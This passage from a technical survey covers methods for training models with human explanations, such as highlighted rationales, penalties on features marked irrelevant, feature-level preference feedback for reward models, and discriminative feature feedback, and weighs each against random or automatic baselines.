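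They also trained networks that select part of a text and classify it from that part alone. On the movie reviews, such a network scored 0.914 (out of 1) with human highlights and 0.920 without them. On six other datasets, the highlights often made the selections more like people's, but this was not strongly related to accuracy. A network that used the pretrained language model BERT to read whole reviews scored 0.970. It had already learned from pretraining much of what the 2007 classifier learned from the highlights.

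### Which highlights are worth learning from

People's highlights can leave out what a model needs. In an example from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), an annotator who had to verify that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 didn't highlight the album's title. A model that sees only the highlight can't fill in the title as a person can. Highlights in movie reviews, by contrast, are redundant, so a model can lose several of them and still be confident in its prediction.

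In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how much highlights could improve a model's accuracy. BERT answered 68.1% of questions about short passages correctly. When they showed it only the sentences people had highlighted, it answered 73.9% correctly. But when they trained a model to find such sentences itself and answer from those, it got 67.0%, which was worse than using no highlights.

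To find out why, Carton and colleagues deliberately corrupted the human highlights. Randomly dropping about 40% of the highlighted words eliminated the advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm, since a missing sentence can make a question unanswerable but an extra one only adds clutter. Ordinary training penalizes both errors equally, so they penalized omissions more heavily, selected whole sentences, and marked the unselected text as unimportant instead of hiding it. Accuracy rose to 71.2%, though this was the best of 72 variants, so the figure may be slightly too high. The same approach gained 1.3 points on a fact-checking dataset and an insignificant 0.4 on a third dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Training only on highlights that had led the model to a correct answer didn't help, and it made results worse on two of the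 datasets.

More recent results are no more consistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested an attention penalty on four transformers and six datasets. BERT got better at recognizing arguments on topics missing from its training data, but the effect varied by task and model. Highlights also didn't help more when they contained enough information to predict the label by themselves. All four transformers had fewer than 200 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

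### Automatic highlights

Human highlights may not be necessary. In *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) repeated the contrast-document experiment with highlights from OpinionFinder, an existing program that detects positive and negative phrases in text. They highlighted the sentences that contained these phrases if the sentence's tone matched the review's label.

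| Highlights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.56% |
| A random quarter of the sentences | 90.00% |
| Human | 91.61% |
| Automatic | 91.78% |
| Automatic and human | 92.50% |

The automatic highlights helped as much as the human ones, even though the two overlapped only moderately. Random highlights produced almost half of the human gain. Deleting a random sentence from a positive review and requiring the score to fall amounts to assuming that the sentence was favorable, and in a positive review that is true more often than not. On short product reviews, where most sentences express an opinion, random highlights did about as well as automatic ones. (There were no human highlights to compare.)

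So a comparison with label-only training overstates what the annotator contributed. Random sentences would have produced 1.44 of the 3.05 points gained from human highlights, without an annotator. To attribute an improvement to people's reasons, a project should also train on random highlights, and on automatic ones if a suitable program exists.

The automatic highlights probably did well because the annotator was mostly supplying common knowledge about which words are praise and which are criticism, and OpinionFinder already included that knowledge. Its highlights were sometimes more useful than the annotator's. For example, the annotator correctly highlighted "impossible to hate" in a positive review, but a classifier that treats words separately learns from this that "hate" is a sign of a positive review. OpinionFinder didn't highlight the phrase. Combining both kinds of highlights worked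 significantly better than using human highlights alone.

Language models can now highlight evidence automatically, as OpinionFinder did, for many more tasks. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compared several models' highlights with human ones on hate speech, then used models to highlight sentiment and grammar datasets, keeping only examples the model also labeled correctly. This removes reasons for wrong labels, but not flawed reasons for correct labels like those Wang and colleagues found. Written reasons show a similar pattern to highlights. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), adding human explanations to a prompt raised one model's F-score by 18% and lowered another's by 24%. Explanations written by language models helped more reliably.

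Automatic highlighting is harder for preferences than for movie reviews, because raters can choose the same answer for different reasons. For example, two people might prefer the longer of two answers about the Titanic, one for its correct date and the other for its background information. A program given only the answers and the label will highlight the same words for both people.

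## Penalizing a model for using features people mark as irrelevant

A person can mark what a model should ignore instead of highlighting the evidence that counts. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a set of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a colorful patch and none of the cancers do. A network trained on these photographs learns to rely on the patch. Someone can mark the patch as irrelevant without knowing how to recognize cancer.

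In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalized models during training for using features that people had marked as irrelevant. This works well when someone has deliberately added a cue to the data that is separate from the real evidence. On harder tasks, marking the wrong features has sometimes helped as much as marking the right ones.

### The gradient penalty

The penalty applies to slopes, which explanation-based neural networks also use and which measure how much the output changes with each input. Let A be 1 for each input that the person marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. Training minimizes

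label loss + λ₁ × Σ(A × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ(weight)²,

where the middle sum runs over every input of every training example. The slope is the derivative of the classes' log-probabilities, added together, with respect to that input. The other two terms are standard. Unmarked inputs add nothing to the penalty, so people can leave most examples unmarked. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes on irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how steep the slopes on relevant ones should be.

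Take the earlier example in which the preferred answer is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The score is a weighted sum, so its slope on length is just the length weight, w_L. Penalizing that slope gives the loss

−log sigmoid(w_A + w_L) + λ₁w_L² + λ₂(w_A² + w_L²).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. If p is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, this means that 1 − p = 2λ₂w_A and 1 − p = 2(λ₁ + λ₂)w_L. Dividing one equation by the other gives

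w_L / w_A = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

With λ₂ at about 0.06, the weights without the penalty are (1, 1), as before.

| λ₁ | Weights (accuracy, length) | Training pairs | Short accurate answer against long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| λ₂ | (1.20, 0.60) | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9λ₂ | (1.44, 0.14) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 99λ₂ | (1.51, 0.02) | 0.82 | 0.82 |

About half of the weight removed from length moves to accuracy, because the model still has to fit the labels. If the rater was actually choosing by length, the model gets worse at predicting their choices, as it does with a confabulated reason.

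Ross and colleagues' version multiplies the length penalty by (1 − 2p)², because the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the score is 1 − 2p. That factor is 0.58 when p is 0.88 and zero when p is 0.5. A model can therefore also lower the penalty by becoming less sure of its answers, without relying less on length.

Their main test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy was about 96%, which matched that of a network trained on ordinary digits.

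λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually keep whichever value does best on held-out data. If that data contains the same cue, this method favors models that use the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the label loss.

Another version of the method needs no human marks. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the steepest slopes as irrelevant, trains another network, and repeats. An expert then picks among a few networks that rely on different features. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to reach normal accuracy.

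### Measuring what a feature contributes

The slope can be zero even when a feature affects the score. Suppose a network adds 3 points to the score for "harmless" whenever a patch is brighter than some threshold. Making a patch above the threshold slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the slope and the penalty are both zero, even though the patch has added 3 points.

Rieger and colleagues therefore penalize contributions, which they measure with a method called contextual decomposition. It goes through the network layer by layer and splits the output into the part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and the part that comes from everything else. Because it scores groups, it can discourage a network from using single pixels, which show only color, without discouraging it from using shapes. They tested this on images of digits whose colors identified the digit in training but were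 reversed in the test. Accuracy was 0.2% without a penalty, 0.2% with the slope penalty and 31.0% with the contribution penalty. The last figure is better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the network was still far from ignoring color.

The contribution penalty also worked on text. In one set of movie-review sentences, "she" appeared only in positive examples and "he" only in negative ones. Penalizing the model for using these words raised its accuracy from 64% to 78% on unbiased sentences containing them.

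The gain on skin photographs was smaller. On test images without patches, the F-score was 0.56 with no penalty, 0.61 with the contribution penalty and 0.46 with the slope penalty. The slope penalty used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues could not tune it properly, so 0.46 may understate how well it can work. Deleting the training photographs that contained patches, without using any penalty, gave 0.59, which is most of the contribution penalty's improvement. Contextual decomposition also needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

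Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, went back to slopes but required them to stay small when the marked region changes. Their penalty is

λ × the largest value of ‖slopes on the marked inputs‖ over all changes of size up to ε in those inputs.

If ε is large enough to take the patch across the threshold, the penalty reflects the steep slope there. Finding the exact maximum isn't feasible for a deep network, so the researchers tried three approximations: random sampling, a directed search, and a guaranteed upper bound. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test examples where it did worst.

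| Data | No penalty | Slope penalty | Best of the three new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22% | 85% | 95% |
| Movie reviews with a planted cue | 0.1% | 65% | 83% |
| Skin photographs | 52% | 63% | 78% |
| Plant photographs | 53% | 65% | 82% |

Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The slope penalty's results on reviews and plants also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. On skin photographs, the slope penalty raised accuracy for the worst group but lowered average accuracy across groups from 82% to 73%, while the new versions raised both the worst group's accuracy and the average. Marking 20% of the training examples was enough to prevent much of the reliance on cues.

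### Correcting the explanation a model displays

Anyone who marks irrelevant features in advance has to guess which ones a model will use. Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting's program CAIPI, introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), shows a person the model's prediction and the features it used. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the model used the wrong features, the person marks those features. CAIPI then adds copies of the example with the same label but different values for the marked features. With five copies per feature, marking three features adds 15 examples. This method doesn't use gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

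Showing people the features a model uses could reveal influences they don't think of. None of the stocking shoppers mentioned position, but they could have crossed it off a list of those features.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) tested both CAIPI's copies and the slope penalty. On pictures of clothing with planted decoys, a network without corrections was right 48% of the time. One copy per image raised this to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the slope penalty. The test used simulated users who never made a mistake.

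Their most convincing result comes from images of sugar beet leaves, some of them infected with a fungus. A network reached 99% accuracy, but heat maps, which show the regions a prediction depends on, showed that it relied on the gel around the leaves. With a slope penalty on the background, accuracy was 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average color of the training images, the original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the penalized network scored 82%.

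In another test, a network recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. After correction, the heat map no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy across five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the test photographs have the same tags. The heat map alone can't show that the network has stopped using the tags.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) identifies the expense of human marks as the main limit on such methods, so researchers have begun to get marks from vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Learning to Look* (2025) replaced human marks with a vision-language model's attention maps. This gave the best results so far on colored digits and came close to methods that use human marks on Decoy MNIST, but the paper tested nothing harder than these two datasets. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*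 (2025), a large vision-language model replaces the person and uses heat maps to flag features that a smaller network shouldn't rely on. Such a model's general knowledge is probably enough to reject a colorful patch next to a mole, but it may not be enough to reject the gel around a leaf, which plant scientists had to identify.

### Why fewer admissible models can mean fewer labels

Marks can also help when no cue changes between training and use, because they narrow the learner's options, as in the earlier count of possible rules. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a version of this. Let H be the set of all models the learner could choose. Each model violates the explanations to some average degree, for instance by having steep slopes on marked inputs, and H(τ) contains the models whose average violation is at most τ. The learner has n labeled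 examples and k examples with explanations, which don't need labels. Among the models whose average violation on those k examples is at most τ, it picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the labeled data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this model on new data is at most

err(best model in H(τ − ε)) + 2Rₙ(H(τ + ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

Rₙ measures how flexible a set of models is by how well its members can fit random labels on n examples. The margin ε allows for the error in estimating a model's average violation from k examples, and it shrinks as k grows. Without explanations, the bound has almost the same form, but its first two terms refer to all of H. Explanations therefore lower the second term and may raise the first.

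For example, suppose a linear model has 1,000 features that vary equally, and someone correctly marks 750 of them as irrelevant. For linear models, Rₙ is at most BC/√n, where B limits the size of the weights and C² is the average squared length of the input. Removing three quarters of the features halves C and therefore the second term. Achieving the same reduction by collecting more labels would take four times as many.

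If some of the marked features do matter, the best model violates the constraint, which raises the first term however many labels there are. Suppose the marks in this example cost 2 points of accuracy, and BC is 1. The differing terms total 0.02 + 1/√n with the marks and 2/√n without them, so the marks improve the bound with fewer than 2,500 labels and worsen it with more. These are only bounds on the error, so the actual crossover could be elsewhere, but imperfect marks should be most useful when labels are scarce. Pukdee and colleagues' experiments fit this. When they derived explanations from simple keyword rules, such as the presence of "delicious" in a restaurant review, their method beat label-only training for most of the dataset sizes they tried.

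The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the labeled ones. In Decoy MNIST, the gray squares in new images would therefore still reveal the digit. A network that used the squares would predict very well, and marking them as irrelevant would be a mistake. So the theory explains how marks can reduce the number of labels needed, but not how they protect a model from a cue that stops predicting the label.

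### Human attention maps and random regions

Models that answer questions about pictures often guess from the question alone. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in the training data, a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this guessing by making different answers common in the test set than in the training set.

In 2019, two methods used people's judgments to make models rely more on the picture. HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, ranks the regions of a picture by how important they were to people answering the question, and penalizes the model if its gradients give a different ranking. SCR, by Wu and Mooney, only requires the correct answer to depend more on important regions than on unimportant ones. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

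*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions, either by inverting people's importance scores or by replacing them with random ones that stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the data. It also tested each version on VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and testing.

| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
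|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CP, training models on the wrong regions produced the full gain that training on human-marked regions did. The two kinds of models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 90% overlap.

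Shrestha and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the VQA-CP training data had dropped from 84% to between 70% and 76%. They concluded that the penalties work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. To check this, they left out regions and added a loss that pulls the score of every answer toward zero, whether or not the answer is right. Applying this loss to 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. Relying less on common answers should lower accuracy on VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and test, and every version did score below the baseline there.

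Models trained on the human regions relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did. But the region that affected the output most was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) attributes such disappointing results to flawed data. In another dataset, GQA, the usual way of matching objects to marked locations labels 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning finds only 2.6. More than half of the "relevant" objects are therefore irrelevant, and some questions concern things missing from the model's input. Better regions might well have beaten random ones. But the original gains still aren't evidence that the marked regions helped, since random regions would have produced the same gains.

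### Better heat maps without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one hospital, and 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from the same direction. The test data reversed these patterns. The marked regions were boxes around the pneumonia and, for the heart task, a circle that left out the edges of the image.

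In the table, AUC is the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so random scoring would give 0.5. Overlap measures how well the steepest slopes match the marked region.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' slope penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
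| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalizes a network if scrambling the pixels outside the marked region changes its internal representation of the image. It gave by far the best predictions for pneumonia, but its overlap was slightly worse than without marks. GradMask had the best overlap for pneumonia but predicted no better than chance. When the hospital or viewing direction had no relation to the disease, the marks brought almost no benefit, and the AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.76 to 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with scrambling. Predictions and overlap improved together on simple artificial images with a planted box in one corner, so success on a planted cue may be weak evidence of success on real X-rays. Viviano and colleagues caution that their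 samples were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied the same problem with cues they controlled. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a colored square, a background type that usually accompanied one type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. Two of their methods act on the network's attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel mattered: one penalizes attributions outside the clothing, and the other aligns them with its outline. These methods raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue became random. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers set each method's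 strength to whatever gave the highest accuracy with random cues, which favored every method in the comparison.

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this through Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A heat map that hasn't been a training target may reveal a cue the network uses. Once training has pushed the heat map toward the right region, a good heat map is weaker evidence that the network has changed how it predicts.

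### Why a penalty helps or fails

A penalty may improve accuracy only through general regularization, with the marks contributing nothing. This happened with VQA-CP, and training on random marks can detect it. But sometimes the location of the marks matters, which would not happen if the effect were purely general. Ross and colleagues made small images that a network could classify by either the corner pixels or the top row. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let a network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 when nothing was marked. Marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy unless there was plenty of data.

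When a penalty improves the heat map but not the predictions, the heat map may describe the network poorly. Developers can check this without another heat map by altering the marked region and seeing whether the predictions change. *GridVQA-X* (2026) tests explanation methods by using a penalty of this kind to train one model that relies on where objects are in a picture and another that exploits planted cues, so researchers know in advance what a correct explanation of each should show. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training loss that improves explanations of which parts of an image a model used. Given Dembinsky and colleagues' results, this improvement doesn't prove that the model's answers now depend on the right parts.

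A third possibility is that the cue and the real evidence are in the same part of the image. A tint covers the clothing as well as the background, and Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing-only images helped less with the tint than with the colored square. Viviano and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their X-rays, where a network can still use differences between hospitals that appear inside the marked region. Better marks would not fix this, because no boundary separates the cue from the evidence.

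Length poses the same difficulty for reward models. A rater can mark the background sentences in an answer about the Titanic as irrelevant, and a slope penalty can make the score less sensitive to those words. But length is a property of the whole answer, so marking particular words can't train the model to ignore it. Copies like CAIPI's could, if someone wrote a longer and a shorter version of the same answer that were equally good. The developer could also make length a separate input to the reward, as in the two-feature example, and penalize its weight.

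## Learning which features a reward depends on

If a reward is a weighted sum of features that people can name, a person's reason for a preference is a statement about the weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) collected such reasons to teach a simulated car how its owner wants it to drive. People watched two drives on the same road, picked one, and then chose the feature most responsible for their preference from a list of seven that included speed, distance to other cars and keeping to the right lane.

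### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu and colleagues treat the answer as noisy evidence. The probability that a person names feature f is

P(f) = exp(β|w_f d_f|) / Σ exp(β|w_i d_i|),

where w is a feature's weight, d is the difference between the two options on that feature, and β measures how reliably people identify the largest contribution. Take the earlier pair in which the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and suppose that the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally likely at first. The label doesn't change this, but with β = 1, the reason does:

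| Weights (accuracy, length) | Before | After one "accuracy" | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| (0, 2) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

No answer completely rules out any set of weights, so a few mistaken reasons have a limited effect. But the formula treats mistakes as independent, so if a rater always says "accuracy" but always chooses by length, the learner will soon assign high probability to the wrong weights.

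Ten drivers answered 20 comparisons with the feature question and 20 without it, and Basu and colleagues trained a reward on each set. In ten new traffic situations, the drivers preferred the car trained with the feature question 74% of the time. The two sets had the same number of comparisons, so this result doesn't account for the extra time the feature question takes.

In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently when they had to name a feature. For two drives whose rewards differ by 1, the fitted models imply that people would pick the better one over 99% of the time if asked to name a feature, and 83% of the time if not. However, the program selects pairs of drives that differ on only a few features when people will be asked to name one, so those choices may have been easier.

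### Comparing items one feature at a time

Peng and colleagues, who ask people which item they prefer on each feature as well as overall, use a model that gives every feature its own score. An item's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Training minimizes

(1 − α) × item loss + α × feature loss.

The item loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The feature loss applies the same formula to each feature separately, so if someone prefers mushroom A's color to mushroom B's, A's color score should be higher than B's. Setting α to 0.5 worked best.

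The feature loss trains the model to predict which colors and smells a person likes, but it doesn't include the weights that trade color off against smell. The model has to learn those weights from choices between whole mushrooms. A feature comparison in this formulation also allows only two answers, so someone who doesn't care about color still has to choose one color over the other. Peng and colleagues therefore also ask people to describe which features mattered.

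### Swapping the features that nobody mentioned

Suppose someone prefers item (0, 1) to item (10, 2) "because of the first feature", which might be how poisonous a mushroom is. Peng and colleagues infer that the second feature was irrelevant, swap its values between the two items and keep the label. This creates a new training pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

The winner's feature values minus the loser's are (−10, −1) in the original pair and (−10, 1) in the new one, so the two score gaps are −10w₁ − w₂ and −10w₁ + w₂. For any w₁, the total Bradley–Terry loss on these two pairs is lowest when w₂ is zero. Training on the original pair alone would have made w₂ negative, although the person had not objected to high values of the second feature.

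With three unmentioned features, swapping any one, any two or all three of them between the items makes seven new pairs (3 + 3 + 1). In general, u unmentioned features allow 2ᵘ − 1 new pairs, or fewer if the items already match on some of them. The full set of swaps pushes each feature's weight to zero separately. Using only the swap of all three would push just their combined contribution toward zero, and nonzero weights could still cancel out.

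A broader version would let unmentioned features take any value. If each feature has three possible values, one explanation with three unmentioned features would produce 27 × 27 − 1 = 728 new pairs. Peng and colleagues chose to swap only values that the person had seen.

The first test of the method used simulated users who judged mushrooms on six features. Either one, three or all six features affected the reward. Models trained on feature comparisons and swapped pairs needed the fewest examples to identify the best mushroom, and models trained only on labels did worst. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. In that case, five features go unmentioned, which allows up to 31 swaps per comparison.

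The flight-booking test used eight features, 20 reward functions and descriptions written by people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The method again needed fewer examples than training on labels alone.

In the user study, 36 people in three groups of 12 answered 30 mushroom questions each. Models trained on the full method's answers again did best. The table compares the burden on the two groups that gave extra information with that on the group that only chose between mushrooms.

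| | Feature comparisons | Feature comparisons and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Found it harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | Not significantly (p = 0.43) |
| Felt more frustrated | Yes (p = 0.01) | Not significantly (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | Not significantly (p = 0.41) |

Oddly, the group with the most to do reported the least difficulty. Peng and colleagues think that describing what matters feels more natural than rating every feature. But with 12 people per group, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the descriptions took no extra effort.

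The researchers also gave the participants a reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The people who described flights had also been assigned a reward function. Features that these people left out usually were irrelevant, so the experiments show that assuming unmentioned features are irrelevant is useful when the assumption is correct, but they don't show how often that is.

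### What silence can mean

A rater may not mention an important feature if it is the same in both items, as when two answers are equally polite. Swapping their politeness changes nothing, so the cautious version of the method does no harm in this case. The bolder version would create pairs in which a rude answer is labeled as preferred to a polite one.

Other features are too obvious to mention. Someone who books a flight doesn't explain that it should go to the right city. Others are hard to put into words, like the atmosphere of a Monet or a condescending tone.

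People can also fail to notice a feature, and a model that learns to ignore it may judge better or worse as a result. The stocking shoppers didn't notice that position affected their choice, and a model that learned to ignore position would be better at judging stockings. But a rater who skips the paragraph about side effects may still care a great deal about them. Swapping those paragraphs would then produce labels that the rater would reject after reading both answers.

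Suppose a rater's true weights for accuracy, tone, length and formatting are (1, 1.5, 0, 0). Answer A is one unit higher than answer B on all four features, so the score gap is 2.5. The rater chooses A and says only "it was accurate". Swapping the two answers' tones changes the gap to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The rater would now choose B 62% of the time, but the new pair is still labeled as a preference for A. Four of the seven new pairs swap tone, so all four are mislabeled because the rater didn't mention it.

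More generally, if the original gap is g and the omitted feature contributed c of it, swapping that feature changes the gap to g − 2c. The label becomes wrong if c is more than half of g.

Suppose there are 1,000 such comparisons. In 900 of them, the rater mentions both accuracy and tone, which leaves two features to swap and gives 3,600 pairs, all correctly labeled. In the other 100, the rater leaves out tone, which leaves three features to swap and gives 800 pairs, 400 of them wrong. About 9% of the training labels are then wrong, although every original label was right. The incomplete explanations also have too much influence, since they make up 10% of the explanations but produce 18% of the pairs. Giving every original comparison the same total weight would cut the share of wrong labels to 5%. A project could also show raters a sample of the swapped pairs and check how often they agree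 with the labels.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, distinguish features that don't matter from features a teacher neglected. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and carefully avoids a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the teacher controlled consistently, and a language model predicts which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero, and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It then asks the teacher to compare movements that differ in the neglected features.

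In simulations, this gave a 13.0% higher reward after five comparisons than a standard method that relied on the demonstrations for every feature. Setting only the irrelevant weights close to zero helped less. Merker and colleagues did not test a robot that treated neglected features as irrelevant, so this is indirect evidence against taking silence about a feature to mean that it doesn't matter.

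In a study with 12 people, telling participants which neglected feature to focus on improved the learned reward and reduced their workload. In the simulations, however, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, continuing to focus on it eventually made the reward worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

### Naming one difference at a time

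*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that classifies cases one at a time and supports each guess with an earlier case. If the guess is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names one feature that separates the two cases. For example, if the learner guesses that a seahorse is a mammal because it is similar to a horse, the teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The learner draws no conclusion about features the teacher doesn't mention.

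The method assumes that every case belongs to one of m groups, such as land mammals or bony fish, and that the learner doesn't know the groups. All members of a group have the same label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other, and the teacher names such a feature. "Lives in water" therefore has to apply to every animal in the seahorse's group and to none in the horse's group. It may also apply to whales, if they are in a different group from horses.

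The learner uses the first case's label as its default guess and builds a list of rules. If no rule fits a new case and the default is wrong, the learner starts a rule with the feature the teacher names. If a rule fits but gives the wrong label, the learner adds a condition to that rule. For example, the horse's rule would no longer apply to anything that lives in water.

The learner makes at most m² mistakes. A rule always fits the whole group of the case that started it, so no group gets a second rule, and there are at most m rules. Each correction to a rule permanently excludes at least one other group, so a rule is corrected at most m − 1 times. Counting the mistake that created it, each rule accounts for at most m mistakes.

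This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, so adding irrelevant ones doesn't raise it. Dasgupta and Sabato proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that no algorithm can do better than a constant times m² in the worst case.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran the method on 101 animals in seven classes, with a simulated teacher that picked a separating feature at random. The learner made 14 mistakes and ended up with eight rules and a default. That implies at least nine groups, for which the theorem's limit is at least 81 mistakes. The researchers didn't run a label-only learner for comparison.

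A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, objected that the method seems to make the teacher build the whole model. The animal experiment partly supports this objection, since the final rules contain 14 conditions, one from each correction. But the teacher only has to describe one difference at a time, and only when the learner is wrong.

The same protocol could work for preferences if each case were a pair of answers. For example, if the learner picks the longer answer because the longer one won an earlier pair, the rater could reply that the longer answer has the wrong date this time. However, the m² limit is only useful if a small number of groups describes the rater's preferences, and a rater who weighs many features against each other may need too many.

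### When the teacher makes mistakes

Teachers sometimes give a wrong label or name a feature that doesn't separate the groups, and some cases, such as the platypus, don't fit simple rules. Dasgupta and Sabato call all of these exceptions. Each exception could get its own group, but this may also require splitting the other groups. Dasgupta and Sabato describe a concept that needs one group when there are no exceptions, but more groups than there are features when the groups must also fit exceptions.

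Their algorithm instead waits for repeated evidence before it changes a rule, and it deletes rules that have become too complicated. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that a simpler change works better. A sound rule never needs more than m − 1 conditions, so the learner deletes any rule that reaches m. With k exceptions, it makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. If every group has a different label, another version makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average. For ten groups, the limits are:

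| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato, worst case | Sabato | Sabato, a different label for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 50 | 30,660 | 590 | 480 |

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop the assumption about groups. They describe a teacher by the label it would give each case and the feature it would name to distinguish any two cases with different labels. For any set of possible teachers, they define a number d that equals the smallest limit on mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee when the teacher never errs.

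In one of their examples, every case is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and the label is always the value of the same feature. The learner starts by guessing "no" and cites a case in which every feature is "no". When the learner first makes a mistake, the teacher names the feature that determines the label, and the learner makes no more mistakes. Here d is 1, but without explanations there is no limit on the number of mistakes. The advantage is smaller if the list is finite. With 1,000 features, a learner that sees only labels and follows the majority of the rules still possible makes at most 9 mistakes.

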